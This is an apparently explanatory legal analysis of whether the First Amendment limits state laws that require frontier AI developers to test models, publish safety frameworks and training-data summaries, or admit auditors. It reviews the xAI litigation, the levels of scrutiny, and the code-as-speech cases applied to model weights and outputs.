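# Whether the First Amendment could block mandatory testing, disclosure and licensing of frontier AI models

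## The duties at issue and how a free speech challenge proceeds

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, and statutes usually define them by the computing power used to train them. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law aimed at the few companies that build such models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the laws' requirements under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. All three categories require companies to make written statements, so they raise questions under the First Amendment to the United States Constitution, which protects "the freedom of speech".

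The First Amendment's text names only Congress, but the Supreme Court has long applied it to the states through the Fourteenth Amendment, so a California statute faces the same limits as a federal one. The amendment mostly does not restrict private parties. A free speech question arises if a state requires an AI company to publish safety documents under threat of a fine, but not if the company publishes them because its customers want to see them. The Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024), an overview for members of Congress, notes that government action includes more than statutes. A single prosecution can violate the amendment, and a condition on public funding may also raise a free speech problem.

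Companies can invoke this protection as speakers. The Supreme Court has held, for example, that a privately owned utility could keep consumer-advocacy material out of its newsletter, one of several similar rulings described in the Congressional Research Service's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). The protection also covers compelled speech, meaning statements that the government requires a person or company to make. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) write in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that a law making an AI company publish information about its products regulates the company's speech, so a court will review it under the First Amendment. Such a law can survive review. Courts have upheld requirements for cigarette warnings and country-of-origin labels on meat, which are also compelled speech.

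### Five duties a law can impose

A law can require a developer to run safety tests on a model, for instance to find out whether it gives expert help with biological weapons. It can require the developer to publish documents, such as a frontier safety framework, which describes how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models, or a model card, which is released with a particular model and describes its uses, limits and test results. It can also require reports to the government that the public may never see, such as notice of a serious accident. It can require the developer to give outside evaluators access to internal material. Or it can forbid the release of a model until an official approves it.

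The First Amendment affects these duties very differently. An order to publish is the clearest form of compelled speech. Testing seems at first to be conduct rather than speech. Requiring approval before release resembles requiring a license to print. If releasing a model counts as speech, that requirement would be a prior restraint, which is a rule that forbids speech in advance or until an official permits it. Courts treat prior restraints with more suspicion than almost any other kind of speech regulation.

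Four state laws matter most here.

| Law | Main duties | Free speech suit known in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2013 | Publish a high-level summary of training data | Yes, by xAI; on appeal |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a transparency report (the state's name for a model card); report incidents | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Duties similar to SB 53's | None |
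| Illinois SB 315 | Duties similar to SB 53's, plus a yearly audit by an independent third party | None |

Unlike the other three laws, AB 2013 applies to developers of generative AI in general and has nothing to do with catastrophic risk, but it was the first of the four to reach a court. The newest is Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Its audit rule is the clearest example so far of a duty to admit outsiders. In a client alert shortly before the signing, the law firm Akerman described SB 315 as the first state law of its kind to require independent safety audits.

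The Illinois law requires testing indirectly. A developer must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk before it deploys a new model. It also faces penalties if it departs from its own published framework, so it must run any test it promises there. None of the four laws makes release depend on official approval, though proposals in Congress would.

### What is already in court

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (since renamed SpaceXAI), sued California over AB 2013 at the end of 2025. A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The judges heard argument on November 18 and had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

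xAI has also challenged laws in two other states, neither of which is about frontier safety. In April 2026 it sued over a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, a case that *xAI v. Bonta* (Simpson, 2026) notes alongside the California one. The Justice Department joined the Colorado suit on April 24, and the state repealed the law before it took effect. xAI is also challenging Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The Justice Department supports that suit too, as *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August.

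Nobody appears to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 as of early December 2026. Press coverage mentions no such case, though reporters can take a while to notice a new complaint. Timing partly explains the apparent lack of a suit in Illinois, since SB 315's core duties begin only in 2028 and Akerman does not expect courts to engage with them seriously before the second half of 2027. Company support also helps explain it, since Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill before it passed (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*).

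That endorsement does not rule out a challenge. Trade associations often sue when their members would rather not do so themselves, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which opposed SB 315, has brought free speech suits against state technology laws before. The federal government could also sue, since the Justice Department set up an AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, 2026 to contest state AI laws. The grounds that the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) quotes from the task force's mandate begin with interstate commerce and conflict with federal rules. They cover free speech, if at all, only through the catch-all "otherwise unlawful".

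In the meantime, the AB 2013 appeal may settle issues common to all these laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reported in July that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger the disclosure duties in SB 53, SB 315 and the RAISE Act. The appeal is largely about which level of scrutiny applies.

### Content, viewpoint and the levels of scrutiny

A level of scrutiny is a test of how good the government's reasons for a law must be and how closely the law must fit them. Which level applies depends first on whether the law is content-based, meaning that it applies because of the subject or message of speech. The Congressional Research Service's *Free Speech* (2023) describes two Supreme Court cases about signs that illustrate the distinction. One town restricted "political" signs more heavily than "ideological" ones, and the Court held that rule content-based.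 The Court held that a city's rule was content-neutral when it put tighter limits on signs advertising something at another location. An inspector would have had to read a sign to apply either rule, but the city's rule depended on where the sign stood in relation to the thing it advertised.

A content-based law is viewpoint-based if it favors one side. A ban on yard signs about a referendum would be content-based, and it would also be viewpoint-based if it covered only signs urging a "no" vote. Courts sometimes strike down viewpoint-based laws without weighing the government's reasons. Neutral wording does not always save a law, because a court may also look at its purpose. The federal flag-burning statute did not distinguish political protest from other burnings, but the Supreme Court blocked a prosecution under it in 1990 because Congress had meant to suppress what flag burning communicates.

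Compelled speech is nearly always content-based, because an order to say a particular thing changes the content of what the speaker says. Disclosure laws therefore face the hardest test unless an exception applies. The most important exception for AI companies is commercial speech, meaning speech tied to a business transaction, such as advertising or product information.

| Level | Where courts usually apply it | What has to be shown | Who has to show it |
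|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Content-based laws | A compelling interest, served by the least restrictive means | The government |
| Intermediate scrutiny, including the *Central Hudson* test for commercial speech | Content-neutral laws; most limits on commercial speech | A substantial interest, served without burdening much more speech than needed | The government |
| *Zauderer* review | Factual, uncontroversial commercial disclosures | A reasonable link to an adequate interest, and no undue burden | The government, on justification and burden |
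| Rational basis | Conduct with no expressive element | That the law has no conceivable legitimate reason | The challenger |

*Zauderer* review, in the table's third row, is lenient, but the Supreme Court still made the state prove that its disclosure was neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), a case about notices that California required from crisis pregnancy centers. The challenger bears the entire burden of proof only in the last row.

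The level of scrutiny can decide a case, as *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989) shows. To control the volume at an open-air bandshell in Central Park, New York City made performers use the city's own sound equipment and technician. A concert organizer sued. The appeals court ruled against the city because less restrictive methods were available, such as setting a maximum volume and letting performers run their own controls. The Supreme Court reversed. The rule had nothing to do with what anyone sang, so intermediate scrutiny applied, and a rule can pass that test even if a less restrictive one would also have worked. The two courts reached different results on the same facts because the appeals court required a closer fit between the rule and the city's interest in quiet.

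The Supreme Court has said that speech restrictions rarely survive strict scrutiny, while most disclosure laws survive where *Zauderer* applies, as Sokhansanj and Arnold note. Lawyers on both sides therefore spend much of their effort arguing over which test applies. Outcomes are hardest to predict under intermediate scrutiny.

Where the government bears the burden, it needs evidence as well as argument. The harm must be real and not "merely conjectural". A state that restricts speech as a precaution must show that the problem is serious and that the restriction will materially help. This could make frontier AI laws harder to defend, because their main aim is to prevent a mass-casualty event that has not happened. The Supreme Court has treated national security as a compelling interest, at least in some settings, and a judge is unlikely to consider preventing a biological attack trivial.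 It would be harder to prove that publishing a document lowers the risk. A state would have to explain what a published framework achieves that a confidential filing or a direct safety rule would not.

### Challenges to a whole law and to one use of it

A company can challenge a law as applied or on its face. In an as-applied challenge, it argues that the law is unconstitutional when the government enforces it against the company's own speech, and a win usually protects only the parties to the case. In a facial challenge, it argues that the law itself is unconstitutional, and a win stops the state from enforcing the provision against anyone.

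The wider remedy is harder to win. Ordinarily the challenger must show that the law would be invalid in every circumstance. In free speech cases the Supreme Court applies a somewhat easier test, known as overbreadth, under which a law is invalid if a substantial number of its applications are unconstitutional relative to its plainly legitimate ones. The Court adopted this test because an overbroad law may frighten people into staying silent instead of challenging it in court.

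*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) showed how much even this version requires. Florida and Texas had passed laws limiting how online platforms could remove or demote users' posts. Two trade associations, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which later opposed SB 315, challenged both laws on their face. One appeals court sided with the associations and another with Texas. The Supreme Court threw out both judgments. It observed that everyone had argued about Facebook's News Feed and similar services, but the laws might also cover direct messages, online marketplaces and payment services. The record contained very little about those.

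As the Congressional Research Service reads *Moody*, a court hearing a facial challenge must now list the ways the law could apply, then choose and apply the right test for each application that touches protected speech. It then asks whether the unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. The challenger must establish the law's reach, but under strict and intermediate scrutiny the government bears the burden of justification. *Moody* did not explain how the two burdens fit together, so the burden will probably shift back and forth during a case.

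Lower courts have followed this instruction. In April 2025 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2025) set aside an order blocking Mississippi's House Bill 1126, a law on children's use of online services, because the trial judge had not done the factual analysis that *Moody* requires.

The obstacle may be lower than it looks for frontier AI laws. The platform laws covered many different kinds of services, whereas SB 315, by Akerman's estimate, covers perhaps a dozen companies that all do roughly the same thing. If a duty raises the same free speech problem each time the state applies it, a court has little to compare. The Ninth Circuit used this reasoning in *NetChoice v. Bonta* in August 2024, when it kept part of a California online privacy law on hold because the contested requirement raised the same First Amendment issues in every application. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly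 in 2021 about a California rule requiring charities to disclose their donors, finding the poor fit between the rule and its purpose "present in every case".

The mix of contents in these statutes, however, makes it harder to strike down a whole requirement. An Illinois transparency report must list the languages a model supports and also summarize its catastrophic risks. A challenger who wants the whole report requirement struck down has to explain why requiring the list of languages is unconstitutional too. A court might well strike the risk summary and keep the rest if the law's parts can stand alone, which lawyers call severability.

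### The preliminary injunction

Constitutional lawsuits take years, and a company that refuses to publish the required disclosures in the meantime risks penalties. Challengers therefore tend to start by requesting a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks the law while the case continues. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the challenger must show that it is likely to win the case, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that an injunction serves the public interest.

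In speech cases the first of these usually matters most, because courts treat even a brief loss of free speech as irreparable. Each side also bears the same burden it would bear at trial. Once the challenger has shown that the law probably restricts or compels protected speech, the government has to show that the law would probably pass the relevant test. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit concluded that California was "unlikely to show" that its requirement was the least restrictive means.

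Even a challenger who is likely to win may not get an injunction. In August 2025, the Supreme Court refused NetChoice's emergency request to stop Mississippi from enforcing its law. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the refusal even though he thought the law was probably unconstitutional, because NetChoice had not shown that the balance of harms favored it at that stage.

A finding that a challenger is "likely to succeed" is a prediction. The judge makes it early, often from written statements, before the parties have exchanged their evidence or questioned each other's experts, and may rule the other way at the end. A refusal to block a law is equally provisional. Judge Jesus Bernal declined to block AB 2013 without upholding it. He thought it too early to say whether the law demanded more disclosure than it needed, and he added that xAI could have "a distinct possibility of prevailing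 on the merits" as the case developed.

Provisional rulings can still matter a great deal. An injunction may keep a disclosure law out of force for years while the models it covers change substantially. An appeals court that explains which level of scrutiny applies gives other judges a reason to apply the same level, however the case itself ends. This is why outside groups have filed briefs so early in the AB 2013 case. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, for example, urges a relaxed standard for laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products, according to its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

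### The order of a court's questions

Courts ask much the same questions in facial and as-applied challenges, both at the injunction stage and at final judgment. Judges vary the number and order of the questions, but a typical sequence is as follows.

1. What does the law regulate? A statute such as SB 315 bundles several duties, so the court has to take them one at a time: publishing a framework is one thing, letting an auditor in is another.
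2. Is that speech? A duty to publish a framework compels speech on any view. If a duty to run a test regulates only conduct, the free speech challenge to it largely ends here, and the state needs no more than a rational basis.
3. What kind of speech is it? A framework might count as product information, which is commercial speech, or as a company's opinion on a contested scientific and political subject.
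4. Which test applies? Product information that is factual and uncontroversial may qualify for *Zauderer* review, and other commercial speech for the *Central Hudson* test. A compelled opinion faces strict scrutiny.
5. Does the law pass? Only now does the court weigh the danger the state wants to prevent, and the evidence that this particular duty would help to prevent it.

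## Whether model weights, training data and outputs count as speech

A law on frontier models can apply to their code, training data, weights or outputs. Engineers write the code that trains and runs a model, and they choose its training data, much of which is text that other people wrote. Training produces the weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Users see only the outputs, such as an essay, a recipe or a working program. American courts have been ruling on code since the 1990s, but lawyers who argue about weights mostly have to reason by analogy.

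Lawyers also distinguish coverage from protection. The First Amendment covers an activity if it applies to that activity at all, and the government must then justify restricting it. It protects the activity only if that justification fails. A ruling that weights are speech would therefore require the government to defend a safety law under one of the tests for speech, but would not by itself defeat the law.

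### Computer code

Programmers write source code in languages such as Python, and trained people can read it. A computer cannot use it until another program translates it into object code, which is meant for machines. Between 1999 and 2001, three appeals courts considered whether either kind of code is speech.

The first case began when Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. Export rules required him to get the State Department's permission before sharing it. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) reports that the department refused permission for both the source code and the academic paper describing the algorithm. Bernstein sued and won. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed that his source code was expressive, because cryptographers use source code to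 express scientific ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The court expressed no opinion on object code because it had no evidence of how people might use it to express anything. It then withdrew its opinion and agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges, but the government settled before the rehearing. *Bernstein* therefore has no legal force, though lawyers still cite it often.

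*Junger v. Daley* (2000) concerned a professor who wanted to post encryption code on his website to show how computers work. The Sixth Circuit went further than the Ninth and held that the First Amendment protects source code in general, because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The court chose intermediate scrutiny because code also makes computers perform tasks, and it sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were constitutional.

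In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the defendant had posted source and object code for a program that unlocked the encryption on DVDs, in violation of federal copyright law. The Second Circuit said that a programmer's instructions to a computer are never speech, but that what a program communicates to an ordinary user may be, depending on the program. It treated code that one programmer shares with another as speech, whether source or object code. The court then applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the ban on posting it, because the law targeted the program's ability to unlock discs and not any idea the program conveyed.

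As Rozenshtein points out, these cases established only that code can be speech. A court still has to ask whether the government is regulating what a particular piece of code expresses or what it does. Many people in the technology industry summarize the cases as "code is speech", which leaves out both this question and how the cases ended. One opinion was withdrawn, another left the outcome open, and the government won the third case.

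The latest rulings concern files for 3D-printed guns. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes computer files for making untraceable plastic pistols and other gun parts. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give unlicensed residents files that can program a 3D printer to make a gun. The company sued, arguing that all computer code is protected expression. A unanimous Third Circuit panel rejected that argument on February 12, 2026, in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Judge Cheryl Krause (2026) wrote that some code is purely functional and that the First Amendment does not cover such code. She rejected *Junger*'s comparison with a musical score because a written score cannot by itself make anything happen.

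Under the Third Circuit's test, a court considers five things:

- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source or object code;
- how people use it in context;
- who is communicating through it, and to whom;
- what purpose it serves;
- what, if anything, it communicates.

The court never applied this test to the gun files, because the complaint lacked the necessary facts. The complaint listed file formats without explaining which could program a printer, and it included plain text files about gun laws, which the New Jersey statute does not restrict. The company had turned down a chance to add detail. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) interpreted the ruling as improving technology companies' chances of winning protection for code, if judges find the code expressive enough.

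Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to take the case. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, its lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), say that the Third and Sixth Circuits now disagree about when a court should consider what code does. Under the Sixth Circuit's *Junger* decision, a court first accepts that source code is speech and considers its function only when weighing the government's reasons. Under the Third Circuit's rule, the court considers function at the start, so a challenger can lose before the government has had to justify anything. The lawyers add that a federal judge in Florida adopted the Third Circuit's five-part test within two weeks and denied a company temporary relief because its pleadings lacked the facts to apply it. Bloomberg Law's *Bonta 'Ghost Gun' Blueprint Suit Draws First Amendment Challenge* (2026) reported that California had sued that company,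 CTRLPew, over the gun files it distributes.

New Jersey first declined to respond to the petition, then filed its opposition on November 25 after the justices asked for a response. The Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) showed no decision at the start of December.

For now, the answer depends partly on which federal circuit hears the case. *Corley* binds federal trial courts in New York, where a developer could rely on it to challenge the RAISE Act. The Ninth Circuit withdrew its *Bernstein* opinion, so federal courts in California are not bound by it. The Seventh Circuit, which includes Illinois, is free to follow either approach.

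### Training data

The Supreme Court's most quoted statement about data is that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech". The Court wrote this in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), while striking down a Vermont law that barred pharmacies from selling individual doctors' prescribing records to certain buyers, chiefly companies that used them to market drugs. Taken literally, the statement would cover any dataset, and perhaps a file of model weights.

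Defense Distributed made this argument about its gun files, and the Third Circuit did not accept it. According to Krause, the sentence in *Sorrell* is dictum, a remark the Court did not need to reach its result. The justices thought there was a strong argument that the prescription records were speech but did not decide the point. They assumed the records were a mere commodity and struck the law down anyway, because Vermont had set out to suppress marketing messages that conflicted with its own goals. On this reading, *Sorrell* is mainly about viewpoint discrimination.

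Krause also discussed *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), about a secretly recorded phone call between union leaders. The Supreme Court treated handing over the recording as speech, like delivering a pamphlet, because the person delivering it wanted the recipient to know what the callers had said. Krause found code closer to an aeronautical chart, which is full of information but which a pilot uses as a tool. The Ninth Circuit had likened such charts to a compass in a 1991 case about a mushroom guidebook.

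Training data does not clearly belong to either group. Much of it is books, articles and forum posts, which are plainly speech when someone publishes them. A law that forbade companies to train on books critical of the government would be hard to defend, and *Sorrell* would help the challenger because the law would single out a viewpoint. Training itself is less clearly speech. A company that runs text through its own computers is not yet telling anyone anything, and *Corley* treated communication with a computer as outside the First Amendment. A challenger could reply that *Sorrell* mentions the creation of information as well as its dissemination, and that a state could silence a speaker by cutting off the material needed to produce speech.

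California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data but does not restrict what they train on. The summary is speech whether or not the dataset is, so a company challenging the law does not need to rely on *Sorrell* to show that the First Amendment applies.

### Model weights

A short Python program can be clear to a beginner, but the weights of a large model are a list of billions of numbers. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that this difference puts weights outside the First Amendment in most cases. People load weights onto a machine to make it do something, not to express ideas to each other, and even a skilled engineer would learn almost nothing from reading the numbers.

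Rozenshtein argues that weights are not speech merely because they convey information to researchers who study them to find out how models work. He uses an example that the legal scholar Orin Kerr devised to criticize *Junger*. The best way for someone to explain how a new padlock works is to hand one over and let the other person take it apart, but that does not make padlocks speech. Everything conveys information about itself, so if this were enough, the First Amendment would apply to everything. The Third Circuit has since relied on the same passage from Kerr, using his examples of robbing a bank and kicking someone in the shins.

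Kerr's padlock example shows that *Junger*'s reasoning was too broad, but it does not settle whether a language model's weights are speech. Examining a padlock teaches people only about padlocks, while a model's weights also hold a great deal of information about the world, which is why people want them. Someone who thinks weights are speech can accept Kerr's argument and still say that a model is more like an encyclopedia than a lock.

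A fuller case against protection appeared during the debate over SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor later vetoed. In *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024) argue that no person writes a model's weights, because an automated process sets them, and that no person can read them. Leading experts had needed months and a lot of computing power even to begin working out what was going on inside a medium-sized model. The three professors conclude that weights fail both parts of a Supreme Court test for when conduct counts as expression, which requires that a person intend to convey a particular message and that viewers be likely to understand it.

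The test may be too strict, because the Supreme Court held in *Hurley* (1995), a case about a St. Patrick's Day parade, that expression does not need a narrow message that can be put into words. Otherwise, abstract paintings and instrumental music would be unprotected. *Corley* is also a bigger problem for this side than Rozenshtein's 2024 article suggests. He wrote that courts have avoided treating object code as protected expression, but on Krause's reading *Corley* did cover object code when one programmer shares it with another. A researcher in New York who published weights so that other researchers could examine them would therefore have a respectable argument for First Amendment protection. Even so, a court would probably apply only intermediate scrutiny, and the defendant in *Corley* lost under that standard.

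Rozenshtein allows for exceptions. A ban on sharing weights might violate the rights of people who want to use the model, just as a ban on selling a video game would violate players' rights even though nobody reads the game's object code. He thinks this exception will seldom matter, because most people use models that run on a company's servers and never need the weights. The First Amendment would also apply if someone published weights to protest AI regulation, but the government could still win under a form of intermediate scrutiny.

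*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis 2024) was the main reply to the SB 1047 article and came out seven weeks after it. Michel Paradis, a lawyer who also teaches at Columbia, separates a model's weights from the algorithms that run it. Algorithms are instructions, and courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny when the government restricts the spread of instructions. The weights are data, and in a language model they encode an enormous amount of human speech. People choose which speech to include and how much each part should count. The Supreme Court had just confirmed in *Moody v. NetChoice* that presenting "a curated compilation of speech originally created by others" is itself expressive, and Paradis sees no principled reason to treat a language model differently. He limits the claim to language models and leaves aside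 systems that only play Go or predict how proteins fold.

Paradis also argues that weights can be speech even though nobody can read them. Nobody can read the numbers in a digital image file either, but the picture is still speech. An algorithm has to decode the file before anyone can see the picture, and the same is true of a music CD and nearly everything online. He adds that a model can carry a point of view. If one developer trained a model only on Fox News transcripts and another used only MSNBC transcripts, the two models would give very different answers. The Chinese government evidently also thinks models carry opinions, since it audits their training data for political content.

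The comparison with images is clever but flawed in an important way. Decoding a photograph gives back the picture the photographer took, but running a language model does not normally give back the texts that went into it. It produces new text that depends heavily on what the user asks. Paradis concedes that a model transforms its source material far more than an image file does, and that it does not convey a definite idea as a sentence does, but he argues that existing law gives no reason why either fact should matter. That position was easier to defend in 2024 than it is now, because under the Third Circuit's test a court would look at what people actually use the weights for, which is mostly to run a model.

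His argument about curation is strongest against a law that interferes with the choices it describes, such as a rule requiring politically balanced training data. It is weaker against a safety rule for models above a certain computing threshold, which leaves a developer free to prefer Fox News or MSNBC in its training data. Developers now also train models partly by rewarding correct answers to programming and mathematics problems, which is hard to describe as compiling other people's speech.

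Mark and Scher (2025), who favor legal limits on dangerous AI, take a third position in *Governing AI R&D* that reverses Paradis's ranking. They argue that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms but not the weights. Engineers write training algorithms in readable languages, discuss them with colleagues and learn similar ones in graduate courses, but nobody discusses a model's weights number by number. They compare the software to the plans for a skyscraper, in which some parts express an architect's vision and others just show where the elevator shafts go.

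They disagree because Paradis asks what a model contains, while Mark and Scher ask who communicates with whom. The decided cases on code fit Mark and Scher's approach better. All of them depended on what people were telling each other through the code, even when the judges disagreed about how much proof of that to require. Mark and Scher rely too heavily on *Bernstein*, however. They write that the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code, but the court expressed no view on the question.

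A court that followed the code cases would probably conclude that weights are not speech in their ordinary use, or that restrictions on them face only intermediate scrutiny. Paradis's position depends on the Supreme Court extending *Moody* from feeds of readable posts to files of numbers that people cannot read. The Court could do that, but *Moody* does not require it.

### Outputs

Outputs are harder to exclude from the First Amendment, because they are usually words and someone usually reads them. But it is hard to decide whose speech they are, because the developer did not write them and the user often does not know what they will be.

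Developers rely heavily on *Moody* here. The Supreme Court sent the platform cases back, but a majority also said that a social media platform is editing, much like a newspaper or the organizer of a parade, when it decides which posts to include in a feed, how to rank them and which to label. The platform keeps its First Amendment protection even if other people wrote the posts or software carries out its policies.

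Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority but wrote separately about algorithms that moderate posts. An algorithm may carry out a choice that people have made, such as removing a certain kind of post. But a company might instead ask an AI model to work out which posts are hateful. Barrett asked whether a human being has then made "an inherently expressive choice", but left the question open.

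A trial judge in Florida considered the question the next year in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A mother sued the company after her teenage son, who had been talking with a Character.AI chatbot, killed himself. The company asked the court to dismiss the suit on First Amendment grounds, arguing that the public has a right to receive information from AI whether or not the AI has any rights as a speaker. Judge Anne Conway refused, writing that the company had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". She also drew on Barrett's question in doubting that any human had made an expressive choice. The case later settled, so her ruling remains one trial judge's view at an early stage, and it does not bind other courts.

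In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the technology policy group TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) makes two arguments against the ruling. The first is based on the reader's rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that let the Post Office hold back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a postcard asking for it. The Court found that the law burdened the addressee's rights. Barthold concludes that the lack of a human author doesn't matter, because what counts is a person's freedom to read something and make up her own mind.

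He then argues that AI companies are editors because they select the training data, decide what behavior to reward and set rules about what a model should refuse to do. When Google's image generator produced Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in early 2024, the public blamed Google, which changed the system. Barthold takes this as evidence that people already see outputs as reflecting a company's choices. He also cites *Hurley*, where the parade's organizers had First Amendment rights even though they did not edit each group's message.

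Salib and colleagues reject the idea that outputs are the developer's expression. ChatGPT can describe the mating behavior of the western corn rootworm, a subject on which OpenAI's engineers presumably have no views. Developers build these systems to produce almost any content, including things that no one at the company knows or believes. Companies also tell users that a model's answers are not the company's views, which is in tension with claiming in court that they are its speech. The parade in *Hurley* is only partly comparable, since its organizers could see which groups were marching.

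The argument from readers' rights is stronger, as Barthold himself says, but it still has gaps. People wrote the propaganda in *Lamont*, and Barthold admits that the Supreme Court has sometimes described the right to hear as the counterpart of someone else's right to speak. Mark and Scher point out that a person who hears a tree fall has not heard speech. They focus instead on the user, arguing that someone who writes a letter with a model's help is speaking through it, as she would through any other tool, even if the wording surprises her. This would protect a large share of outputs without treating either the model or its developer as the speaker. It works less well for an AI agent that takes actions its user never thought of.

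The two sides disagree less about outputs than their papers' titles suggest. Salib and colleagues agree that courts should strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticize the government. They regard general-purpose models as tools for expression, which get some protection but less than speech itself. They expect courts to apply intermediate scrutiny, or something similar, to a rule aimed at dangerous capabilities. Barthold would apply strict scrutiny to most rules about what a model may say, although he accepts that states can regulate an AI company's cybersecurity and energy use. Even if outputs are fully protected speech, the government can punish some of what a model might produce. Salib and colleagues give the examples of speech that is integral to a crime or materially assists foreign terrorists.

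Barrett's question may matter more in California than elsewhere. Barthold criticizes the Ninth Circuit for relying on her concurrence when it decided *NetChoice v. Bonta* in 2025 (not the 2024 privacy ruling of the same name). If the court continues to look for a human choice behind what software produces, AI companies will have to show how their own decisions shaped the outputs.

### What the answers change for testing and disclosure laws

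A disclosure law compels speech whatever the courts decide about models, so a state cannot avoid the First Amendment by proving that weights are only numbers. The status of the model could still affect which test applies to the disclosure. If a model is an ordinary product, a report on its risks looks like product information, and the state can argue for one of the more lenient tests for commercial speech. If a model is an edited compilation, requiring the same report looks more like ordering a newspaper to explain its editorial decisions. Of the four state laws, AB 2013 is the most vulnerable to this argument because it requires disclosures about the selection of training data, where the comparison with an editor is most convincing. A summary of catastrophic risks under SB 53 has less to do with editorial judgment.

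Whether weights and outputs count as speech matters especially for a duty to test. If neither is speech, an order to test a model resembles an order to inspect a machine, and the state needs only a rational basis. Under Paradis's theory, a law that burdens the creation of language models because of their size should face strict scrutiny, as a law limiting the resolution of photographs would. This would threaten any testing rule that covers models based on computing power. Salib and colleagues would start from intermediate scrutiny for many safety rules, so even scholars who defend such laws expect states to need some justification.

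The status of weights matters most for laws that restrict who may have them, such as export controls or a requirement of official approval before release. If a court found that weights are speech, a challenger could call those laws prior restraints. None of the four state laws imposes such a restriction or requires developers to publish their source code. A law that required publication would compel speech under both *Junger* and *Corley*. Even under the Third Circuit's stricter test, a developer could probably show that its engineers use training code to explain their methods to one another.

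## Whether a duty to test a model restricts speech

A duty to test a model requires a company to give the model questions or tasks, grade the results and keep a record. This is much easier to defend than a duty to publish the results, because it compels conduct rather than speech. But language models complicate that defense, because their answers are mostly words and someone has to read them to grade them.

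### When a law regulates conduct

Most human activity involves some words, and people can do almost anything to make a point. Courts therefore need a way to tell a law about speech from a law about conduct that affects speech only incidentally, as a side effect. The main test comes from the Supreme Court's *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). David O'Brien burned his draft card to protest against the Vietnam War, and the government prosecuted him under a law against destroying the cards. The Court assumed that burning the card was partly expression but upheld his conviction anyway. It said that a rule about conduct may limit expression incidentally if it meets four conditions:

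1. The government has the constitutional power to make the rule.
2. The rule furthers an important or substantial interest.
3. That interest is unrelated to suppressing expression.
4. The limit on expression is no greater than the interest requires.

Draft cards proved that a man had registered and reminded him to report a change of address, and burning a card defeated both purposes regardless of his views on the war. The Court later explained that a rule meets the last condition if the government's interest "would be achieved less effectively" without the rule, so the condition is less strict than it sounds. The *O'Brien* test is a form of intermediate scrutiny.

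Most disputes are about the third condition. The Court distinguished O'Brien's case from a 1931 case in which California had punished people for displaying a flag as a sign of opposition to organized government. California objected to the message. If the government regulates an act because of what the act communicates, it cannot rely on *O'Brien*.

A challenger also has to show that the conduct is expressive in itself, or *O'Brien* does not apply. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights, Inc.* (2006) (*FAIR*). Some law schools had restricted military recruiters because they objected to the military's policy on gay service members. Congress threatened to withhold funding from their universities unless the schools gave the military the same access as other employers. The Court ruled for the government without dissent, because the law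 governed what the schools "must do", not what they could say. Someone who saw a recruiter interviewing students elsewhere on campus could not tell whether the law school was protesting or had run out of rooms. The arrangement conveyed a message only if the school explained it. The Court added that if an explanation were enough, a man who announced that he was withholding his income tax in protest could make judges review the tax code under the First Amendment.

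A developer that refuses to run a biosecurity test is in much the same position. It may object to government oversight on principle, but nobody would learn that from the absence of a test. If running the test is not expressive either, the state needs only a rational basis for requiring it.

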